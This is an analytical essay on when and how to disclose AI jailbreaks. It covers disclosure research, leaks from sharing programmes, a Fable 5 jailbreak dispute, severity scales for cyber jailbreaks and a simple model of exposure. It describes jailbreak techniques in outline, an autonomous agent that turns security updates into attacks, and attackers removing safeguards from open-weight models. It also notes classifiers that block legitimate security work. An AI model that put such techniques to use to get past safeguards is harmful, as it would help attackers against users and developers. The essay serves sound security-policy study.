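Researchers have studied the effects of publication for much longer in conventional software, where they can count attacks before and after a flaw becomes public. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used download records from 11 million computers to check whether malicious files that exploited known flaws had appeared before the flaws were disclosed. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks.

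Attacks using secret flaws lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Disclosure gave all other attackers access to flaws that only a few had known about.

The increase is a weaker argument against publishing than it looks, because the study can't show how many of these attacks succeeded. Disclosure usually comes with a fix, and an attack on a repaired computer fails. The figure is also the largest increase, from a very low starting point, and attackers had already found the 18 flaws useful. The 312 days are an argument for disclosure, since victims could hardly defend themselves against a flaw they had never heard of.

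*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared security flaws published in full straight away with flaws first disclosed only to a limited group. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The effect was stronger when many other flaws were disclosed at the same time, perhaps because security staff were too busy to deal with them all. But the total volume of attacks was about the same, so full disclosure mainly brought attacks forward.

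Earlier attacks do more harm because fewer potential victims have installed the fix. The comparison may be biased, though, because researchers chose how to disclose each flaw, and those who published in full may have picked flaws that were easier to exploit.

Attackers ignore most published flaws. Google's analysts saw attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). But attackers move quickly when a flaw is valuable. One group exploited a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within a week.

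A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can fix it for every user at once, whereas a software company has to wait for thousands of customers to install an update. Publishing a jailbreak after a fix therefore gives attackers little against that developer's model, although the method may still work on other companies' models. Whether attackers gain more than defenders also depends on how much detail the publication contains.

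### When a sharing circle leaks

A leak reaches fewer people than publication, but it can happen before a fix is available and without the defenders knowing. A well-known case involves the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), set up in 2008. It gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft products shortly before the public updates, so that they can prepare protection for their customers. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking the secrecy agreement that members sign, after attack code from the programme appeared online.

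In July 2025, attackers broke into more than 400 organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. Bloomberg then reported that the company was investigating whether the attackers had learned of the flaws through MAPP, a suspicion based mainly on the timing.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher demonstrates an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin and gives Microsoft the details |
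| 24 June, 3 July and 7 July | MAPP members receive information, according to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest |
| 7 July | The earliest attempted attacks that Microsoft later found |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases its first updates, which turn out to be incomplete |
| 14 July | Code White, a German security company, announces that it has reproduced the attack |
| 18 July | Investigators see attacks on a large scale |

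The first attackers could not have worked out their method from the updates, which came out a day later. Childs thought a leak from MAPP was the most likely explanation, but the timing doesn't rule out that attackers found the flaws independently or got the details some other way. The much larger wave of attacks began after the updates were public and Code White had shown that others could reproduce the method, so a leak, if there was one, may explain only the first attacks.

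That August, Microsoft restricted what it shares with members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to their governments. It did not say whether it had found a leak. These members no longer get "proof-of-concept" code, which demonstrates the attack. They get a general written description instead, at the same time as the public update rather than before it. In terms of the levels of detail in the first section, Microsoft moved them from the exact prompt to the technique. Honest Chinese security companies now have less time to protect their customers.

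The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, all American, which limits the number of places information could leak from. But the risk grows with membership. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking each year, a group of six would have about a 6% chance of at least one leak, and a group of 100 would have about 63%. Including more developers, as the Forum plans, would help the companies that most need warnings but would also raise this risk.

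Thieves can also target the reports. Some of the criminals Anthropic caught in 2026 appeared to be collecting reports that researchers had submitted through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for information about flaws. They used the reports to prepare attacks on particular companies. The "jailbreak repositories" that Forum members have exchanged would be an even better target, because a thief would get many working methods at once.

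### When attackers work it out from a fix or a hint

Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, and that the changed lines tend to point to the flaw the update fixed. The attacker then looks for computers without the update. The whole process used to take skilled people a lot of time.

In November 2026 Google reported that a system called exploit_agent had turned security updates into attacks without human involvement. The system compared popular web applications before and after an update, looked for the flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it. Google's analysts found it on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. Victims' data on the same server suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

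Other attackers have also become faster. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, attackers who were probably using AI targeted hundreds of organisations four days after the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut, a printer management program. But publishing a fix doesn't give everyone a working attack. After October updates fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP, hundreds of supposed attacks that didn't work appeared online, and defenders still had to check them.

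Outsiders usually can't compare a chatbot before and after a fix, because the developer changes the model or its classifier on its own servers. Users see only that some requests now fail. An attacker who already knew the method learns that the company has noticed it and can move to another company's model, but someone who didn't know it learns almost nothing. Fixing a chatbot therefore reveals less than releasing a software update.

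A vague description, such as the one-sentence account of the weather-forecast trick, is riskier because it spares an attacker part of the search. A language model can help with the rest, as it helped the defenders in Peng and colleagues' experiment. In the invented example above, a hint like this cut the cost by nine tenths. Nobody seems to have measured the real figure, but FAR.AI could estimate it by giving descriptions of varying detail to its software and recording how much sooner the software finds a jailbreak.

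### Open-weight models cannot be recalled

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy. The developer can release a safer version, but it can't change the copies people already have. Companies usually fix a jailbreak by updating a classifier on their servers, but people who run their own copies can leave the classifier out.

A new jailbreak adds little for an attacker who runs an open-weight model, since they can retrain their copy until it stops refusing. Underground markets already sell models with their safeguards disabled. Attackers use open-weight models partly to escape the companies' control. One group linked to China set up its own in cloud systems it had broken into, to get round the blocks on commercial models, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*. The exploit_agent system could also use locally run models, as well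 as several commercial ones.

Publication matters more when the victim is the one running the model. Suppose a small company uses a downloaded model to sort its email, and a researcher publishes a prompt injection that works on that model. The developer may fix the next version, but the company stays vulnerable until it replaces its copy. It may not know that it needs to, because the developer has no list of who downloaded the model.

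Open-weight models also help people attack closed ones. An attacker can test thousands of prompts on a private copy, where no company can see the failures or ban the account, and then try the best ones elsewhere. *JailBound* used a similar approach, and some of the attacks it developed on a small open model also worked on closed ones. An attacker who reads a general description of a new technique could refine it in the same way, and the closed model's developer might see only the working version.

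## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged, and who decides?

The harm from a leaked jailbreak depends on what it lets attackers do that they couldn't do before, and people can disagree about that. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic and several other companies then drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks.

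### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against such use. Mythos has fewer, and at first only trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it to defend computer systems.

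Researchers at Amazon, one of those partners, found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

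The two sides described the jailbreak very differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which were minor and already known. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but warned that withdrawing models over jailbreaks like this one would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

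According to CNAS, the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also says that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model, and that researchers at several other companies had also broken Fable's safeguards. Anthropic mentioned neither point in its statement, and said that as far as it knew, the government had received one potential jailbreak.

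Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This is good evidence that the flaws in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the method, which might also uncover harder flaws. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the company ran the tests itself. It also called the behaviour routine defensive work, yet later listed exploit development among the uses Fable should block.

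Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The government allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had withdrawn a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly.

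Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". The government and the company had agreed on a fix without publicly settling how serious the jailbreak was. Critics faulted the response for opposite reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that even narrow jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk areas such as cyberattacks. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that the classifiers frustrated many security specialists by blocking legitimate work. When its writer asked Fable for recent research on jailbreaks, the question triggered the classifier.

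### How the draft scale works

If every model can be jailbroken, finding one jailbreak isn't enough reason to withdraw a model. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. Regulators also need to know how hard the remaining gaps are to find and how much harm they allow, which the proof doesn't show.

In early July Anthropic published the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, written with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes.

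| Axis | What graders ask | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools do the job as well | Output at expert level, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
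| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or as easy to find as if it were |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that gives experts new abilities, but only after days of careful prompting, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model lists 100 flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify the real ones.

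Graders add the four scores to get an initial level. Adding makes sense if each point stands for a multiplication of the risk, since

$$\log(G \times B \times W \times D) = \log G + \log B + \log W + \log D$$

where $G$, $B$, $W$ and $D$ are the sizes of the four factors. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" but doesn't derive it from a formula like this. One axis gets special treatment. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4. Help with SQL injection (the old attack on databases through web forms) that any common tutorial would give is CJS-0.

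The initial level is a minimum, which graders can raise but not lower. They can raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, for instance because no fix is likely soon, because the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another, or because it has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. The grader is usually the developer, which would benefit from a low score, so the rule at least prevents it from arguing a bad result down afterwards. The developer can still score each axis leniently, and a zero for capability gain ends the assessment.

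The assessment of Amazon's report would probably have ended there, with a capability gain of zero, because Anthropic's evidence indicated that weaker models could do everything in the report. The scale therefore includes the comparison with weaker models that Anthropic used to defend itself, even though Amazon, whose researchers had found the jailbreak, helped draft the scale.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

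Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a component that a huge number of programs use to record events. It let attackers take over computers remotely, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model so that it finds this flaw, and grades the jailbreak's severity at different dates.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbroken model does | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
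| Other tools that could find it | None, by assumption | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | High | Zero |
| What graders do next | Score the other three axes | Stop |
| Result | A serious jailbreak | CJS-0 |

The 2021 case also shows why graders may need to raise a jailbreak's severity level. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets no points for breadth, which would lower the score of a jailbreak even if it had exposed one of the most dangerous flaws in years. One of Anthropic's reasons for raising the level is a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

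The fall to CJS-0 doesn't break the rule against lowering a level, because graders would be making a new assessment against today's tools. This seems right for measuring what an attacker gains, but it makes the score a poor record of how well the safeguards worked, since the model breaks its rules in the same way in both cases.

The moving baseline also lets one company's weak safeguards lower the severity rating of another's jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5's safeguards for under $300. If graders count what an attacker can cheaply get from Grok as an existing tool, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a well-defended model provides no capability gain. This may describe the attacker's options accurately, but a developer could then leave a jailbreak unrepaired because a competitor's model is worse, and the competitor could make the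 same argument about a third company's model.

### Publishing a jailbreak raises its score

Suppose a researcher finds that the weather-forecast trick also makes a model uncover serious flaws that no other tool can find. The trick scores zero for discoverability if the researcher tells only the developer and the developer trusts them to keep quiet, but it gets the maximum score if the researcher posts it online. Publication therefore raises the total, and may raise the level, even though the model behaves the same way.

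A researcher could raise a jailbreak's severity score by publishing the prompt. The higher score would reflect a real increase in danger, because many more people can use a public technique. Publishing the software flaws that the prompt uncovered could lower the score, because once defenders and their scanners know about a flaw, a model that can find it gives attackers nothing extra, as with Log4Shell.

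Secrecy is not a strong reason for a low score, because a reporter who promises not to reveal a trick can't know whether somebody else has already found it. Attackers had already found the secret software flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied. The draft is also unclear about how to score a trick that anyone could stumble on. It should get the highest score because it might as well be public, but it also fits the description of a zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

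The rule could also lead companies to respond more slowly to a jailbreak reported confidentially than to the same one posted on social media. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to calibrate its response to new jailbreaks and promises to start on preliminary protections immediately for the most severe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that some researchers already publish to force a quick repair, and a lower score for confidential reports would give them another reason to publish. Graders could avoid this by keeping two scores, one for the danger now and one for the danger if the technique leaked, and basing the repair deadline on the second.

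### Developers grade their own failures

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often with rubrics that outsiders can't see. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have reason to understate a successful attack. Gleave's organisation tests models for many developers before release and still finds that the developers contest its severity ratings and decide alone when to make repairs. His organisation might benefit from more outside testing, but it has seen how several companies handle jailbreak reports.

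The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software makers maintaining the system that scores their own vulnerabilities, as some do. Its writer would prefer to develop the scale within OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is working on its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The writer is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and US government agencies, so moving the work there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

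Anthropic's publication of the draft answers part of the complaint, since anyone can now read the criteria for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale for that reason and want other developers to join. Outsiders can also check some scores. For example, anyone with Amazon's report could run the same requests on Claude Haiku 4.5 and see whether it produces the exploit code. But outsiders can't check how many people have already used a technique, because only the developer has records of its users' conversations.

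Under CNAS's proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and judge their severity, and the government would match its response to their findings. This would have helped in June, when the Commerce Department acted while the facts were in dispute. But agencies also have a reason to overrate severity, because officials may be blamed for an attack if they miss a dangerous jailbreak, while a needless shutdown mostly hurts the developer and its customers.

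Nobody has the job of settling a disagreement between a developer, a finder and the government. Anthropic's draft explains how to arrive at a score but not how to challenge one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert should hear appeals, and that a company's leaders should have to approve any decision to overrule the expert. The company would publish the number of such decisions, so that a habit of undergrading would damage its reputation. In the longer term, they want a clearinghouse to do the grading, using a rubric that all the leading developers helped write. These measures wouldn't have been enough in June, because the government can restrict a model whatever an expert decides.

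### Rubrics that measure different things

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a jailbreak one developer puts in its top category might "barely raise an eyebrow" at another. The published alternatives to CJS show how this could happen.

CNAS proposes four axes: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the content is) and diffusion. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in the CJS scale, separates a jailbreak that works for one question from one that keeps working through a long conversation or an agent's multi-step task. This could matter a great deal for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps. Diffusion is similar to discoverability but distinguishes a published technique from a published prompt.

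0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes the tests of a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak tactic from 0 to 10. In one test, on anthrax, software checks how much of the relevant dangerous content an answer contains, and a researcher needs at least 70% to qualify. This doesn't measure how much the answer adds to what an attacker already knows, so a jailbreak that repeated dangerous material from old books could pass a test like this without adding any capability.

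Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to extend the CJS scale beyond cyberattacks, which would be hard in areas such as dangerous biology. To measure capability gain for software flaws, a tester can run several models on the same code and see which ones succeed. Nobody can safely test this way whether an answer helps someone make a pathogen, so graders would have to rely on experts' judgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest using existing standards such as BioTIER where possible. Until the scale is extended, it leaves out some of the jailbreaks that could do the most harm.

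A score is also a poor measure of the danger in a particular deployment. The same jailbreak would get the same CJS level whether it was used on a customer-service chatbot or on an agent that controls a company's servers. Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique, Kumari reports in *Explained*. Both approaches can be used if the developer grades the technique and each customer works out what it could do to their own systems. Resilient Cyber doubts that most customers will do this, because they didn't do it for software flaws.

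Conventional security has long rated software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a model. Resilient Cyber mentions research finding that choosing which flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a decision process that considers, among other things, whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its third version could let organisations cover the same risk with about an eighth of the repair work. A version of EPSS for jailbreaks would need records of which techniques attackers use. Each developer has only its own records, so the companies would have to pool them, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum.

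### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. Anthropic and the three partners it named in its draft all belong to the Forum. OpenAI and Meta also belong but weren't named in the draft, so the new version gives the approach wider backing.

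The Forum's framework uses the same four factors under slightly different names, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up the severity of a jailbreak, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. Graders combine severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain still matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. A jailbreak gets 3 for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be with no safeguards, and 3 for scope if the same technique works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack.

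The Forum seems to have removed the ambiguity about simple tricks that are kept secret. As Tom's Hardware describes it, a jailbreak gets 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or specialised equipment. That description doesn't mention whether a trusted reporter has kept the technique secret. Publication still raises the score, because a technique that anyone can look up and use gets 3. Suppose the weather-forecast trick scored 2 for capability gain, 1 for scope and 2 for ease of deployment, and was very expensive to find. Its four scores would total 5 out of 12 before publication and 8 afterwards.

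The framework keeps the moving baseline, which includes what attackers can already do with less protected models. An attacker who wants to flood a website with traffic can already use such a model or hire a criminal service, so a jailbreak that only helps with this scores 0 for capability gain. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scoring 0 can still be harmful, and that companies should handle such cases under their ordinary policies.

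Like Anthropic's draft, the new version covers only cyberattacks. The organisation behind it, the Forum, consists of the companies whose models it would grade. According to Kumari, the Forum plans to test the new version on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. In the meantime, the Forum advises against relying on the ratings.

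## When should an attack method be published, and in how much detail?

When somebody publishes a jailbreak, attackers and defenders both learn about it. The CJS scale covers only the extra danger, not the benefit to defenders, so a finder can't use it to decide whether to publish. People in conventional security have argued for decades about how to disclose flaws. Some would publish everything at once, some would wait for an embargo (an agreed period of secrecy) to end, and others would announce the finding but keep the working details private.

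### The case for publishing everything

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Security specialists now summarise this as "no security through obscurity". On this view, a safeguard that fails once someone publishes a description of it was already weak. Attackers are already looking for the gaps and won't announce what they find, its supporters argue, so secrecy mainly keeps honest people uninformed.

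Publication also lets researchers check each other's work. Without the prompts, other researchers can't confirm that a jailbreak works, measure how many models it affects or test whether a proposed defence stops it. Peng and colleagues tested their rapid defences on six known jailbreak strategies, which they couldn't have done if the people who found those strategies had kept them secret.

A developer that learns of a jailbreak privately can keep postponing the fix because its customers don't know about the problem. Attackers can exploit the jailbreak for a long time, as they did with the secret software flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied. Publication puts pressure on the developer to fix the flaw and reaches defenders who belong to no sharing group, such as a hospital that runs a downloaded model. The hospital may not be able to tell from a short warning whether its own set-up is vulnerable,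 but its staff could test it with a working example.

People often claim too much for Kerckhoffs's principle. It is a good reason to publish how a safeguard works and invite people to break it, but a weaker reason to publish a jailbreak that still works. Designers who follow the principle assume that the enemy knows the system, but it doesn't oblige anyone to tell the enemy about a particular hole. An army can replace a stolen key by issuing another, while a developer whose classifier has a gap needs examples of the attack and time to retrain.

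### The case for an embargo

An embargo, as in coordinated disclosure, gives the company time to protect users before an attack method is published. The company still has a deadline, and other researchers still get the details when the embargo ends. If the fix works, attackers learn about the vulnerability only after it has been closed.

The publication date is hard to choose. A short embargo may end before the company has finished its repairs, while a long one gives anyone who already has the method more time to use it against people who have never heard of it. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and the companies finish their repairs at different times, so almost any date will be too early for at least one of them. David C doubts that developers will ever fix prompt injection completely, so there may be no safe date for publishing those attacks.

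### The case for withholding the working details

The finder of an attack can release more detail later but can't take back a working prompt once it is public. The cautious course is therefore to tell the public that the attack exists, what harm it could do and roughly what kind of weakness it uses, and to give the prompt only to the companies that have to fix that weakness. In the imaginary lock case, the public would read that unusual formats can get past safety training, and the developer would receive the weather forecast prompt.

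Publishing only a general warning makes most sense when a single successful attack could do enormous harm, such as by getting a model to help make a pathogen, or when nobody can repair the vulnerable copies, as with open-weight models. But outsiders then have to trust the finder, and a company can call a failure too dangerous to describe when it is merely embarrassing. A small developer that sees only the warning may also be unable to build a defence from it.

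### When does disclosure help security?

The legal scholar Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, concluded that "no security through obscurity" and the military's opposite slogan, "loose lips sink ships", hold under different conditions. As Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) summarise his argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, disclosure tends to help with open-source code because programmers can rarely keep its flaws secret and openness prompts other people to repair them. But an army gains nothing by publishing a map of its land mines, because outsiders have little to teach it.

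Swire's model rates each condition only as high or low, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a largely admiring review. One condition is how much an attacker learns from each attempt. Somebody testing a chatbot sees every refusal and can try again within seconds, so a developer can't expect to keep the limits of its safeguards secret for long. A jailbreak that took a specialist months to find could stay secret longer, since most attackers would never find it by trial and error.

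Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's conclusion that cybersecurity and physical security have no necessary difference. He wrote on the Full Disclosure mailing list that people notice when somebody has stolen their chair, but may not notice that somebody has hacked their computer. This is a good point, because secrecy about an attack method harms victims more when they can't see the attack and don't know what to look for. Chatbot developers are partly in this position. They have records of past conversations, but may need an outside description of an attack before they can find it in them.

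Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, thought it too simple to ask whether disclosure helps or hurts, because the question assumes a finder discloses every detail, which he said supporters of disclosure don't recommend. His objection matters for jailbreaks because a one-sentence description and a working template have such different effects that a finder has to decide separately whether to publish each.

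Developers can also have competitive reasons for secrecy. In a follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition separately. A developer that withholds the details of a jailbreak may protect the public, but it also avoids showing its rivals how its safeguards work, so outsiders can't easily tell which reason weighed more.

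### Is AI different from ordinary software?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the decision also borrowed from computer security. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published it on the grounds that criminals could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models weren't dangerous, then accepted that they were but thought this a reason for more openness. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and published their version to show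 that holding it back was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that arguments about disclosing software flaws would apply to AI research. In their framework, attackers gain from a publication only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have obtained it anyway. The most skilled attackers could have discovered it themselves and the least skilled can't apply it, so those in between gain most, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if somebody can find a solution and spread it at a reasonable cost.

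Defenders can usually fix software flaws easily. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw, and computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing such methods was normal.

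Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI would often resemble the locks. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects AI-generated material may not solve the problem, because attackers can train their systems to evade it. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused would harm security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They based this on examples rather than measurements. They also considered only security, and the other benefits of open science could justify publication even when it harms security.

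Their argument was about AI research in general, and it only partly applies to jailbreaks. For a chatbot that its developer can repair centrally, Zellers and Socher have the better argument, provided the developer acts quickly. Open-weight models are more like the locks, because their developers can't repair them centrally. Prompt injection is a worse case still if every replacement model is also vulnerable. Where one answer could help somebody make a weapon, repairing the model a week later doesn't stop a person who already has that answer from using it.

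Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the common excuse that a finder may as well publish because another researcher soon will. If all researchers reasoned this way, they would all publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that researchers ask which decision they want the whole field to adopt. However, if attackers would find the method themselves, that does count in favour of publishing.

### A simple model of exposure

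A rough calculation shows how these considerations interact. Let $r$ be the number of attacks a week that use a method and $w$ the number of weeks until the company repairs the weakness. The expected number of attacks is

$$A = r \times w$$

Publication raises $r$ because more people learn the method, and shortens $w$ because the company is under pressure and more people are working on a defence. The numbers in the following table are invented.

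| What the finder does | Attacks a week | Weeks until the fix | Attacks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody, and the company eventually finds the weakness itself | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Publishes everything, and the fix is quick | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Publishes everything, and the fix is slow | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Shares it in confidence, and nobody leaks it | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Shares it in confidence, and it leaks at once | 30 | 4 | 120 |

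Publishing is better than silence if the company can repair the weakness in a week, but much worse if it needs three. The two options are equally good when the repair takes 40/30 weeks, or a little over nine days. Evidence on how fast defenders can train on a new attack therefore matters as much as any principle about openness.

If the chance of a leak is 10%, the expected number of attacks after sharing in confidence is

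$$0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 120 = 19.2$$

This is better than any of the other choices, but it depends on the recipients keeping the secret. With a leak probability of $q$, sharing is better than publication with a one-week fix only if

$$8(1-q) + 120q < 30$$

which means that $q$ must be below 22/112, or about 20%. Compared with publication followed by a three-week fix, sharing remains better until $q$ reaches about 73%.

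The 20% limit also restricts the size of the circle. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking a given report, the circle can have 21 members before quick publication becomes the better choice. The Frontier Model Forum, with six members, is well within that, but a scheme with more than a hundred would exceed it unless its members were less likely to leak.

The calculation assumes that a leak happens immediately and goes unnoticed. A leak halfway through the four weeks would lead to 64 attacks instead of 120, and sharing would be better than publishing as long as the risk of a leak was below about 39%. If the company noticed an immediate leak and finished the repair within a week, sharing would never do worse than publishing. Members of a sharing circle therefore have reason to watch underground forums for signs that their own reports have leaked.

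The model can also include the level of detail. Publishing less detail helps only if it slows attackers more than defenders. Suppose a finder publishes only a general description of the technique, and this leads to 10 attacks a week because some attackers can't turn it into a working prompt. If defenders need two weeks to write their own examples and train on them, there are 20 attacks in total, fewer than with full publication and a one-week fix. If they need four weeks, there are 40, the same as if the finder had stayed silent.

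### What the model leaves out

The model counts every attack as equally harmful, and dropping that assumption can reverse the result. Suppose the two attacks a week that happen under secrecy come from a skilled group whose attacks do ten times as much harm as anyone else's. After publication the group continues, and other attackers add 28 ordinary attacks a week. The table compares the harm, counting an ordinary attack as 1.

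| What the finder does | Total harm |
|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 400 |
| Shares in confidence, with a 10% risk of a leak | 91.2 |
| Publishes everything, with a one-week fix | 48 |

Quick publication is best in this case because it stops the skilled group three weeks earlier than sharing would. But if one attack in a thousand helped somebody make a pathogen, the number of people who could try would matter far more than the average harm.

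Some weaknesses also have no fixed $w$, because a company may retire a vulnerable open-weight model years after a method becomes public, or never. Other developers may need longer than the one that received the report, so each model needs its own calculation. The calculation also leaves out attacks that fail and any longer-term benefit from researchers who study the method and find a defence against the whole family of attacks.

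The hardest problem is that a finder doesn't know $r$ or $w$. Developers could estimate both from their records by counting attempts at a jailbreak before and after its publication and measuring how long their repairs took. The main accounts of jailbreak disclosure don't include these figures, so the model is more useful for showing what to measure than for settling a particular case.

### What MLCommons publishes and keeps back

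MLCommons had to decide whether to publish the whole collection of attacks in its jailbreak benchmark, and in how much detail. The attacks were already known, but a ready-made set with working code would save an attacker a lot of work, and nobody can centrally fix the eight open-weight systems in the test. Maple and colleagues set out which materials they publish and which they reserve for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

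| Material | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each system's overall grade and the change in its safety under attack; averages across all systems for each type of harm and of attack | Each system's results for each type of harm and of attack |
| Attacks | The broad categories | The particular attacks, the rewritten prompts and the code |
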